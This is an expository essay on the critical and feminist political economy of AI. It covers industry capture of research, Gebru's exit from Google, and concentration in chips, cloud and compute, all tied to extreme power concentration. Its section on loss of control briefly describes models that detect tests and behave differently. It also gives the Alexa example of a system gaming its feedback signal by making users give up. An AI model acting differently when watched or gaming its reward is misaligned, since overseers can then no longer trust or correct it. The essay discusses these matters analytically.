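# Feminist and Critical Political Economy of AI and the Risk of Catastrophic Power Concentration

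## What the critical political economy of AI studies, and what counts as catastrophe

The critical political economy of AI studies the ownership, labor and resources behind artificial intelligence, and the power they give, with the aim of changing them. Its scholars ask who owns the chips and data centers, who labels the data and at what wage, and who decides which research gets done. Feminist political economy also examines the unpaid, underpaid and hidden work that an economy needs, and how that work is divided by gender, race and class. Most of this scholarship deals with harms people already suffer, such as low pay, toxic waste or surveillance on the job. Does it also apply to the worst outcomes AI could cause?

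Some of the scholars would rather not take up the question of catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, a research organization that opposes the power of the big technology companies, complains of a misplaced focus on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". But the institute itself studies concentrated power, and researchers who do study hypothetical worlds have come to study it too. These researchers worry about extreme power concentration, in which so few people control a society or the world, and so securely, that most others lose any effective say. Both groups write about concentrated power, but it is not obvious whether they mean the same danger by it.

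### Where the approach comes from

The approach is older than the current industry. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in the *Socialist Review* in 1985, Haraway (1991) promised a political myth "faithful to feminism, socialism, and materialism". The essay is famous for its cyborg, part organism and part machine, but some of it is political economy. In the section *The 'homework economy' outside 'the home'*, Haraway borrows the term "homework economy" from Richard Gordon. The term includes electronics assembly done at home, but Gordon used it more broadly for a restructuring that gave work in general the traits once ascribed to women's jobs. Work becomes "feminized" in this sense, whether men or women do it, when employers can take a workforce apart and put it together again at will, and when the working day has no reliable end.

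Haraway wrote that the new technologies made the homework economy possible but did not cause it. She also pointed to the mobility of capital, the attack on unionized jobs and the collapse of the welfare state. Critics of AI still argue this way, looking at the people who decide how the technology is used. Haraway's worst case is a society split in two, with most people, and especially people of color, living in "general redundancy and impotence" under the control of technologies that range from entertainment to surveillance. This is recognizably extreme power concentration, but she gives it only one sentence and doesn't explain how the people on top would get there or stay there.

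Three decades later, Crawford and Joler (2018), in *Anatomy of an AI System*, tried to map everything involved in answering one request to an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Kate Crawford was a researcher at New York University and Microsoft Research, and Vladan Joler was a professor at an arts academy in Serbia. They start with a woman carrying a sleeping child, who asks the Echo to turn on the hall lights. Miners dig up lithium and cobalt for the device, factories make and assemble the parts, low-paid workers label training data, servers process the request, and people eventually pick through the toxic waste. Crawford and Joler sort these steps into the extraction of materials, of labor and of data. They include the woman in the map because, although she bought the device, Amazon also keeps her voice commands as raw material, and her reactions help to train the system.

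A scale of incomes runs along the left side of the map. At one end, Crawford and Joler place cobalt miners, who earn about one dollar a day according to Amnesty International. At the other is Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, who made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. They calculate that a child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years of non-stop work to earn what Bezos made in one day. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Bloomberg index behind the Bezos figure tracks the value of his fortune and not his pay, but correcting for this would not close the gap. A more serious weakness is that Crawford and Joler write that both wealth and power end up "in a very thin social layer", but their numbers only cover wealth. These figures cannot show how a fortune gives its owner power over people who never worked for them.

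Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) offers a partial answer. Building AI at scale takes a lot of capital, so the people who already have capital decide what it is for. In a passage quoted in the review *Have you read?*, Crawford writes that AI is therefore "designed to serve existing dominant interests", and she calls it "a registry of power". The review also highlights the industry's ties to the military and state surveillance, which matter more for catastrophe than anything in the market.

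The AI Now Institute, which Crawford co-founded, has made the most sweeping version of the claim. In *Artificial Power*, the institute repeats its 2023 position that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech" and explains how that concentration came about. Around 2012, it became clear that developers could greatly improve their models just by giving existing methods more data and more compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models). A few firms already had plenty of both. They hired the talent, and their laboratories came to dominate the main research conferences. Each larger model then made it more expensive for everyone else to enter the field. Part of this account is corporate capture, in which a company influences research or regulation strongly enough to bend it toward the company's interests. For this part, the institute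 relies on a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker.

As evidence, the institute points to the few companies left after two years of supposed disruption: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on money from larger firms. The market is concentrated, but it still has several rivals, and market shares alone do not show how one small group would come to be in charge of everyone. The institute adds that its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well". This makes the case stronger as a criticism of companies, but it also separates the institute from most AI-risk researchers, whose worst scenarios require systems that work very well.

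### What makes a political economy feminist

Feminists look beyond who owns the data centers to the work of raising, feeding, teaching and caring for the people on whom paid production depends. They call this work social reproduction. The philosopher Nancy Fraser gives the standard theoretical account in *Contradictions of Capital and Care*. She argues that capitalist societies depend on this work completely while treating it as if it were free, and that they have long assigned it to women. These societies also undermine it, because their drive for limitless growth takes time and money away from the households and communities that keep the workforce alive.

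This applies to AI's well-paid elite as well as to its poorest workers. *The Gendered Geographies of AI Labor* (2026) starts with the household of an engineer who seems to do nothing but work, where someone else handles the meals, visas, child care and next move to another city. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends the comparison to ordinary users, whose unpaid online activity, like housework, is necessary, mostly invisible and easy to pass off as friendship.

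Other authors began by studying biased data and later turned to ownership. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) describe a feminism that starts from the equality of all genders, demands organized action to achieve it, and pays attention to race and class. They admit that when they published their book on data science in 2020, they did not have to deal with the near-total capture of AI research by corporations. Now, they write, anyone who examines power in AI has to put economic power at the center. Gurumurthy and Chami, in *The Deal We Always Wanted*, also call their approach feminist and start from concentrated economic power. Hoang Minh (2026), in *From Machinery to Social Reproduction*, takes a Marxist-feminist approach and argues that AI reorganizes and hides human labor, where others see it replacing labor.

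Much of the best-known work does not claim to be feminist. Crawford and Joler take their framework from Marx and from Christian Fuchs, a theorist of digital labor. The AI Now Institute argues from market power and antitrust law, as does much of the writing on capture. Writers on capture ask who steers the technology, while feminist political economists ask whose work the whole system depends on. The second question is relevant to catastrophic power concentration because people whose work is indispensable have leverage over those above them, and they lose it if machines can do the work.

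### Two tests for catastrophe

A catastrophic outcome is harm that is both very large in scale and very hard or impossible to reverse. Scale means how many people are harmed and how badly. Reversibility means whether those people, or their courts, governments or children, could undo the harm. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, apply much the same two tests to power. Lawmakers do not always use both. The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Emergo by UL, a medical device consultancy, depends on reach, serious negative effects and whether these can spread at scale, but not on whether anyone could repair the damage.

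A monopoly that overcharges does harm that falls short of catastrophe. The AI Now Institute recounts that US antitrust enforcers have proved Google holds an illegal monopoly in search and advertising. If a company in that position charged advertisers 10% too much, very many businesses would lose some money and shoppers would pay slightly higher prices, but nobody would lose a vote or a home over it. The harm would be widespread but mild, so it fails the test of scale. It also fails the other test, because a court can order the firm to change its conduct, a rival can undercut it, and the people who overpaid can get money back. Antitrust cases drag on for years, and winning one does not necessarily fix the market, but the people harmed still have ways to seek a remedy. That would change if the monopolist gained the means to disable the court, or the voters and officials who support it.

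Critics are right that the tests leave out some serious harms. A child hurt in a cobalt mine may never recover, and it is no comfort that such children are few compared with the world's population. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes the related point that people who reserve the word "safety" for human extinction imply that discrimination by a police system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. But the two tests are meant to pick out outcomes that nobody can correct afterwards, not to rank whose suffering counts. A society that relies on correcting its mistakes has reason to treat those outcomes separately.

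### Three cases

AI could lead to such an outcome in three ways: people could use obedient AI to dominate others, AI systems could escape everyone's control, or harm could accumulate without either of these happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis with over 100 contributing experts, uses a similar division, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* gives as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use matches domination only loosely, because IISD's examples are crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological or chemical dangers, whereas a government or company that gained lasting control through AI might break no law.

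In **domination with obedient AI**, the technology does what its owners want. A ruler or a company uses it to watch people, to replace workers and officials who might refuse an order, or to coerce rivals. This case falls within political economists' expertise because the outcome depends on who owns the systems and who can say no to the owners.

**Loss of control.** Understanding this case requires knowing how developers make a model. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program sets these numbers, rather than a person writing them by hand. It gives the model a stretch of text with the next word hidden, the model outputs a guess, and the program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text.

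Next comes post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes as refining a model for specific tasks after it has been trained on datasets. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, or software checks whether code runs, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters toward whatever scores well. Data work is the human labeling, rating, filtering and correcting that developers use to train and test their models. *Towards a feminist understanding of digital platform work* (2025) places data workers at the bottom of the field's professional hierarchy. The finished parameters are stored in a set of files. A developer can keep these files and sell access to the model, or release an open-weight model, whose parameters others can download and run even if its data and code stay closed, and which nobody can recall once enough people have copies.

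Crawford and Joler describe how Alexa, the software in the Echo, infers the quality of a reply from what the user does next, with a repeated question as a sign of failure. But users who have given up don't repeat the question either, so a system trained on that signal alone could score well by making people give up. This would be a small example of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Bad scoring is only one cause of misalignment, because a model can also learn something that fits the score in training but not in other situations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly has separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified.

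AI models have become harder to check. Some can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to the safety report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A misaligned system is manageable as long as people notice the problem, switch the system off and retrain it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions.

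Bristow and colleagues dislike the word "misalignment", partly because it can be a euphemism. Calling a biased system misaligned when it causes someone to lose a job makes an injustice sound like a technical fault. They also point out that the word leaves open whose goals an AI system should follow. A system perfectly aligned with a dictator is a case of domination, so engineers could completely solve the technical problem without reducing that danger, or could make it worse. A ruler who trusts his machines to obey him may also be mistaken.

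According to Bristow and colleagues, the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and their main factual disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Bristow and colleagues call it a caricature to divide the concerns as people often do, with domination and present-day harm assigned to ethics and loss of control to safety.

Fraser gives the clearest example of accumulating harm in the critical literature. She writes that no society that systematically undermines social reproduction can last for long, and she believes present-day capitalism is doing this. No one has to intend the result, because the damage adds up as each employer and ministry saves a little on care.

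Fraser's own history gives grounds to doubt that the damage would be irreversible. In the 1800s, factories exhausted women and children so quickly that Marx and Engels mistakenly thought capitalism was in its final crisis. Legislators then limited their exploitation, and in the following century states paid for schools, health care and pensions. Fraser stresses that these repairs were partial and that much of the burden fell on women and colonized peoples. She also says the twentieth-century reforms happened mainly because the working classes forced them. Accumulating harm becomes catastrophic in the full sense only if the people it hurts can no longer force such changes.

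## How companies came to steer AI research

People can force a change only if they know what is harming them. With AI, they mostly have to learn this from researchers, many of whom work for the companies that sell it, take money from those companies or need their equipment. The AI Now Institute's account of this dependence comes from Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute and once headed a research group at Google.

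### Whittaker's argument

Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from the data and compute that a few large companies had amassed, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, her account begins in 2012 with the success of AlexNet, a program that recognized objects in pictures.

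If progress depends on data and compute, researchers who want to take part depend on whoever owns them. Companies also sponsor doctoral students, keep offices on campuses and co-sponsor public research programs, such as the one on "fairness" that Amazon runs with the US National Science Foundation. Whittaker thinks this gives the companies influence over the direction of research and over the universities that do it. In *The steep cost of capture*, a mostly sympathetic blog post, Shah (2025) expects researchers to praise large language models (the kind behind chatbots) to please their donors, and to ostracize skeptics. Because these researchers would still look impartial, their support would help the companies win public money for AI, most of which would end up with the companies. Whittaker concludes that the companies are remarkably well placed to influence what everyone else learns about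 AI, and what stays unknown.

The first step in Whittaker's argument is the weakest. A professor and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet with graphics cards that anyone could buy, so the event that opens her story did not need a company's resources. There have also been scientific breakthroughs since then. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. But researchers at Google invented the transformer, in 2017, and companies put it into their own models almost at once, which tends to support Whittaker's point about dependence.

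Shah has two other objections. The first is that simple methods with more computing power have repeatedly beaten cleverer designs, so the companies that scaled them up learned something new rather than just repackaging old algorithms. The second is that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have done this too, not only the established giants. Shah concedes that this does not make researchers any less dependent on industry's goodwill. The rest of Whittaker's argument depends only on leading research now costing more than universities can pay.

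*Capital and CHI* (2025) extends this argument to the study of how people use computers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* cites Whittaker in discussing whether AI research has narrowed to ideas that suit influential companies.

Whittaker compares the present with the Cold War, when the US military funded much of American science. She argues that the military shaped what academics came to know and punished dissenters. The historian Stuart Leslie, whose book on MIT and Stanford is the subject of *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), similarly argues that the Cold War determined what scientists and engineers studied, what they built and where they worked.

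Funders can steer research without giving orders. A laboratory that depends on missile contracts hires people who know about missiles, and those people train the next generation. The comparison between the Pentagon and AI companies is weaker when it comes to punishment, because there was only one Pentagon, while a professor who offends Google can still go to Microsoft or a public funder. Having other funders helps a researcher who has fallen out with one company, but it does little for a critic of the whole industry.

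### Measuring the dependence

In a 2023 *Science* paper, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson tried to measure industry's lead in AI research. Brookings has published their main figures, with some updates.

| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New US doctoral graduates in AI | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences (at least one industry author) | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
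| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 standard tests (alone or with universities) | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies came to steer AI research largely because they had more money to spend on it. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about what Google spent on one laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019. In Canada, academic demand for the chips used to train models rose 25-fold from 2013, and the national computing service could recently meet only 20% of it. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

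Whittaker's claim is about who decides what to study. The best evidence for it in Brookings is a study by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which found that company researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and compute, at the expense of work on social and ethical questions and on uses such as health care. The 96% figure is the most dramatic, but it is about who builds the biggest models, and most conference papers in 2020 still had no industry author.

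More recent studies suggest that industry's presence has leveled off at a high level. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on language processing and sorts their authors by employer. Between 2002 and 2018, fewer than a quarter of each year's papers had an author with a company affiliation. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024. Only about one in ten of these industry papers had company authors alone, and the rest were collaborations with researchers outside industry.

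Companies fund papers directly less often than they co-author them. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues searched the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% by 2022. These numbers are a lower bound because authors don't always name their funders. The database also didn't cover NeurIPS, one of the two most important machine learning conferences. The decline may mean that companies now publish on their own websites instead.

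Papers that companies fund or take part in are cited far more than others. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as the rest. Gnewuch and colleagues also found that industry-funded research cites other industry-funded work only 2% more often. They call this research insular, which is a strong word for such a small difference. The citation gap could reflect influence, or it could mean that people with more compute and better-paid colleagues do more useful work.

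### Grants, tobacco and values

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to see who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received one. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had some tie to these companies.

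The percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unclear. If none of those people had taken company grants, the overall share would fall to 29%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 73%. The figure for ethics researchers also means less than it appears to, because 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, again 58%, had company grants. Companies evidently funded AI professors in general, and nothing in these grant figures suggests that they singled out the ethicists.

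Abdalla and Abdalla compare this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of research. In 1954, cigarette makers announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would cooperate closely with those who safeguard public health. They set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Some of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often picked the projects, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. They preferred to fund basic cancer research or studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

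Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose tobacco as a comparison partly because it provokes disgust, which they hoped would make readers look harder at a familiar arrangement. They also say the comparison is imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because damage to democracy is harder to trace to an algorithm than a death is to cigarettes. They think the companies' incentives are enough to corrupt people, even without intent. They do not claim intent, because no lawsuit had forced out internal papers like those that exposed the tobacco companies' motives.

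Another way to look for influence is to examine the values that researchers express in their papers. Abeba Birhane and colleagues did this for the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and its main rival, ICML, as described in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. In the 2021 version of their study, the most common value was performance, found in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalize were also common. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that even technical-sounding values like accuracy are not politically neutral. For example, a more accurate face-recognition system is also a better tool for surveillance.

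But engineers would probably want their programs to perform well even if no company had ever paid them. To show that company funding is responsible, someone would have to compare the values in company-funded papers with those in other papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) presents software that could make this comparison for very large numbers of papers, but it leaves that for future work.

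### Gebru's departure from Google

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI. She had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Google colleagues and outside academics. The paper covered the risks of ever larger language models, including the energy they consume, the prejudices they absorb from their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers had told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

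Gebru says that Google then fired her, and Biometric Update also describes it as a firing. She had asked who objected to the paper and why, and had offered to discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. Instead, Google ended her employment immediately. In the message informing her, Google also complained about an email she had sent to a group of women colleagues and their allies criticizing the company.

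Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. By his account, her team gave internal reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks, and the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that she then set conditions for staying, and that Google declined them and accepted her decision to leave.

The two accounts agree that Google's managers objected to the paper, which criticized a technology in which the company had a large stake, and that they had the power to keep their employees' names off it. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. Even if Dean was right about the paper's flaws, giving a company this kind of control over research on its own product is a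 poor way to find out whether the product is safe.

The paper came out in 2021 despite Google's attempt to suppress it, with one author under the transparent pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. The dispute brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had. Gebru then founded an institute for research free of the big companies' influence, with $3.7 million from foundations, about a four-hundredth of what Google had spent on DeepMind in one year. An employee with Gebru's reputation could risk being stubborn, but a junior researcher who saw what happened to her might choose another subject.

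### Does the money change what researchers find?

Companies could get favorable research by changing the views of the people they pay or by paying people who already agree with them. Counts of grants and co-authors are compatible with either.

The best reason to suspect that money changes results comes from outside computing. Bosten and Kleinberg cite reviews of medical research in which studies funded by drug companies tended to favor those companies. In nutrition science, the odds of a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion were about seven times higher in studies funded entirely by industry than in studies with no industry money. This is also a correlation, which could arise because food companies choose to fund scientists who already like their products.

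Some well-funded scientists reach conclusions their funders may not welcome. The Brookings analysis, which warns about industry's influence, comes from an MIT project that discloses grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, retells a case from Benjamin Wilson's new history of Cold War science. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became heroes to later activists for an article opposing a weapon, which they published while they had contracts with weapons makers. Their first draft had supported the weapon, but the editors of *Scientific American* persuaded them to oppose it. The contracts did not determine what they published, but they might have if nobody independent had read the draft.

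Researchers may also adapt their work to the compute they have before anyone offers them money. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita discuss a survey in which academics worried less about compute than the two had expected. Those who lacked it had already settled into subfields and projects that didn't need much. This counts against the idea that academics are begging companies for computing time. Counting grants would also miss this form of steering, because researchers who have moved to topics that need less compute are no longer studying the largest models.

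Bosten and Kleinberg suggest distinguishing the two explanations by comparing individual researchers' work before and after they join a company. If money changes researchers, their topics and conclusions should shift after they join. If companies choose researchers who already agree with them, the difference should appear years earlier. The study would also need a comparison group of similar researchers who stayed at their universities, since someone whose views are already changing may seek a company job.

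Grants allow a cleaner test. A company with more good applicants than it can fund could choose among them by lottery, and an outside team could then compare what the winners and losers published. Neither test would detect findings that a company never released. To find those, investigators would need the company's internal records, or a second team with the same access but a different funder to repeat the company's tests.

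It is hard to find out who pays AI researchers. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main association for language-processing research did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes an article on how governments should use evidence in AI policy, in which five of the seventeen authors did not disclose their ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

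The evidence so far indicates that companies influence which topics AI researchers choose and whose work gets noticed. Given what happened in medicine, companies plausibly also change what researchers conclude, but nobody has shown this for AI. But a company can steer a field without changing anyone's mind. Tobacco companies, for example, looked for scientists who already doubted that smoking caused cancer, gave them grants and made sure the public heard from them.

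### Who can examine a frontier model

Outside researchers usually use the most capable models as paying customers do, by sending in text and reading what comes back. This is enough for some important work. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, an academic, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had gender and racial biases by feeding them photographs and checking the answers. Gebru worked for Microsoft at the time, and one of the systems was Microsoft's.

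A researcher who sees only a model's answers cannot read the training data, inspect the parameters or learn what the company's own tests found. The company can also change the model during a study or close the researcher's account. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Brookings noted that OpenAI and Google kept the details of their training secret, which made it largely impossible to examine how they had developed their models. Anyone can examine the parameters of an open-weight model without permission, but the companies with the most capable models mostly keep their parameters closed. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, critics need access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets, so they have to accept a conflict of interest to get their evidence.

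Outsiders are in a worse position to discover the dangers of AI than they were with tobacco. Doctors could study smokers without the cigarette makers' permission, and they found the link with cancer in their own patients. With a frontier model, the first signs of danger may appear inside the company, during training or internal use, long before any outsider can try the model. The company's employees may be the only people who know that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or that an executive has had it trained to serve one person.

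Companies also produce much of the most influential research on how to look for such problems in their own products, along with many of the tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025, with an average of 78 citations each. Corporate research was most influential in alignment and the testing of models before release. One innocent explanation is that the companies have the models and the people who understand them.

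Companies that steer AI research can also influence when governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in obscuring the evidence to deny risks and delay action. If officials wait for proof that only the industry can supply, the industry decides when they act. Some critics instead accuse AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to seem important. Companies could do either because few outsiders can check their claims.

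Capture is dangerous because it delays the discovery of harm that cannot be undone, even though the biased research itself can be corrected later. Litigation exposed the motives behind the tobacco companies' research funding in 1998, 44 years after their promise in the newspapers. Many people died in the meantime, but courts and legislators could still act once they knew. Learning the truth that late would not help if people could no longer stop an AI system, or if its owner had taken control of the courts.

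## How control of chips, cloud computing and data concentrates

AI companies, like professors, depend on other people's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. The companies they rent from buy many of their chips from Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia designs chips but has no factories, so it relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC in turn needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Each supplier's power over its customers depends on whether they could go elsewhere.

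### From the mine to the chatbot

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, which is equivalent to having fewer than about five and a half equal companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for most layers of the AI supply chain as of July 2026.

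| Layer | Leader's share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models (on the OpenRouter platform) | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | top three, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | top three, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | largest of three makers, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
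| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, a metal in some chips | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about AI monopolies is mostly about the least concentrated layers. The pattern isn't entirely regular, since copper mining, at the start of the chain, scores only 1,206. The gallium figure is also for China as a whole, and companies within China may compete with one another. But the Chinese government can stop them all from exporting at once. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

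Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a chipmaker would hardly notice if its price doubled but would have to stop production if the supply ran out. Akimitsu argues that across the whole supply chain, the danger is losing an input rather than paying more for it. This matters for extreme power concentration because high prices mostly make a monopolist rich, while a company or government that can cut off supplies can also make demands.

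Chipmakers have few competitors largely because factories are so expensive. According to *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a new factory for advanced chips cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion in 2023. TSMC was then the only company making the best chips for both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so it could decide whose orders came first.

Nvidia's position is strong but less secure. According to Akimitsu, a single firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI chips. *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, by the research organization Epoch AI, gives Nvidia a lower share, at over 60% of all AI computing capacity, with chips from Google and Amazon providing much of the rest. Those two companies use many of their chips in their own data centers, which probably explains part of the gap between the two figures.

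Nvidia's software, CUDA, also makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. CUDA lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general calculations, and they have written many tools for it over the years. Using other chips takes more work or rarer skills. OpenAI and Meta have both developed alternatives to CUDA, but Vipra and Myers West noted in 2023 that OpenAI's ran only on Nvidia's chips, while Meta's ran on many kinds but was not tuned to any of them. They also cite Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the chips that people already have. Hooker expects other ideas to become more expensive to try as chips become more specialized. This would protect the companies whose chips suit today's methods.

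Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has the largest share, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that roughly three quarters of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though that estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

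The owners use some of this compute for purposes other than building chatbots. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Google and Meta also need AI chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as probably very lucrative. These companies can earn money from their chips even if chatbots disappoint, while a developer that sells only AI models does not have this other source of income.

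The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their yearly investment since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In 2026, Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion in investment planned for that year by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together. JS Tan of MIT argues that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) has made cloud companies even more intent on scale and on owning expensive equipment.

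Power for new data centers can be slow to get, even for rich companies. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008, according to Akimitsu. Companies whose data centers already have power have a head start that a richer rival would need years to make up.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the leading cloud companies. According to a report by the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, described in The Nation (2025), the three keep customers by making prices hard to understand, charging different customers different amounts for the same service and making it needlessly difficult to switch. A concentration index of 1,410 therefore understates their power over existing customers. It is equivalent to a market with about seven equal suppliers, which would give a new customer plenty of choice,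 but a company that has built its whole business on one cloud may in practice have only one supplier.

The figure for AI models has a different weakness, because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many competing models and so attracts people who like to switch. Its data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly. Akimitsu acknowledges that the figure is only a snapshot of one platform. Another measure, which counts the frontier models that each organization produces, gives an even lower index of about 490, but it doesn't account for how many people use each model.

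Companies with widely used products have a further advantage in selling AI because they can add it to those products, while a newcomer with an equally good model would first have to persuade people to try it. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of *Artificial Power*, describes how Google put its Gemini model into the search engine that a court had found to be an illegal monopoly. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant through the office software that many companies already use.

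### Fixed costs and friendly investors

Developers have to pay for training before a model earns anything, and that cost is much the same whether the model gets a thousand customers or a hundred million. Vipra and Myers West estimate that the final training run of GPT-3, in 2020, cost $4.6 million or less, and that GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million in total. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), later cited an estimate of $650 million for Google's Gemini. According to the summary in Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, they expected the market for the most advanced models to become extremely concentrated, partly because training costs were doubling every six months.

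Training costs limit how many companies can compete. Suppose customers spend R a year on AI models, and companies keep a share m of this after paying the cost of serving them. If N equal companies divide the market, each has a gross profit of mR/N. Each must also spend F a year on training, so it can survive only if mR/N is at least F. The market therefore has room for at most mR/F companies. With invented figures of R = $60 billion, m = 0.5 and F = $10 billion, the limit is 30/10 = 3 companies, and all three just break even.

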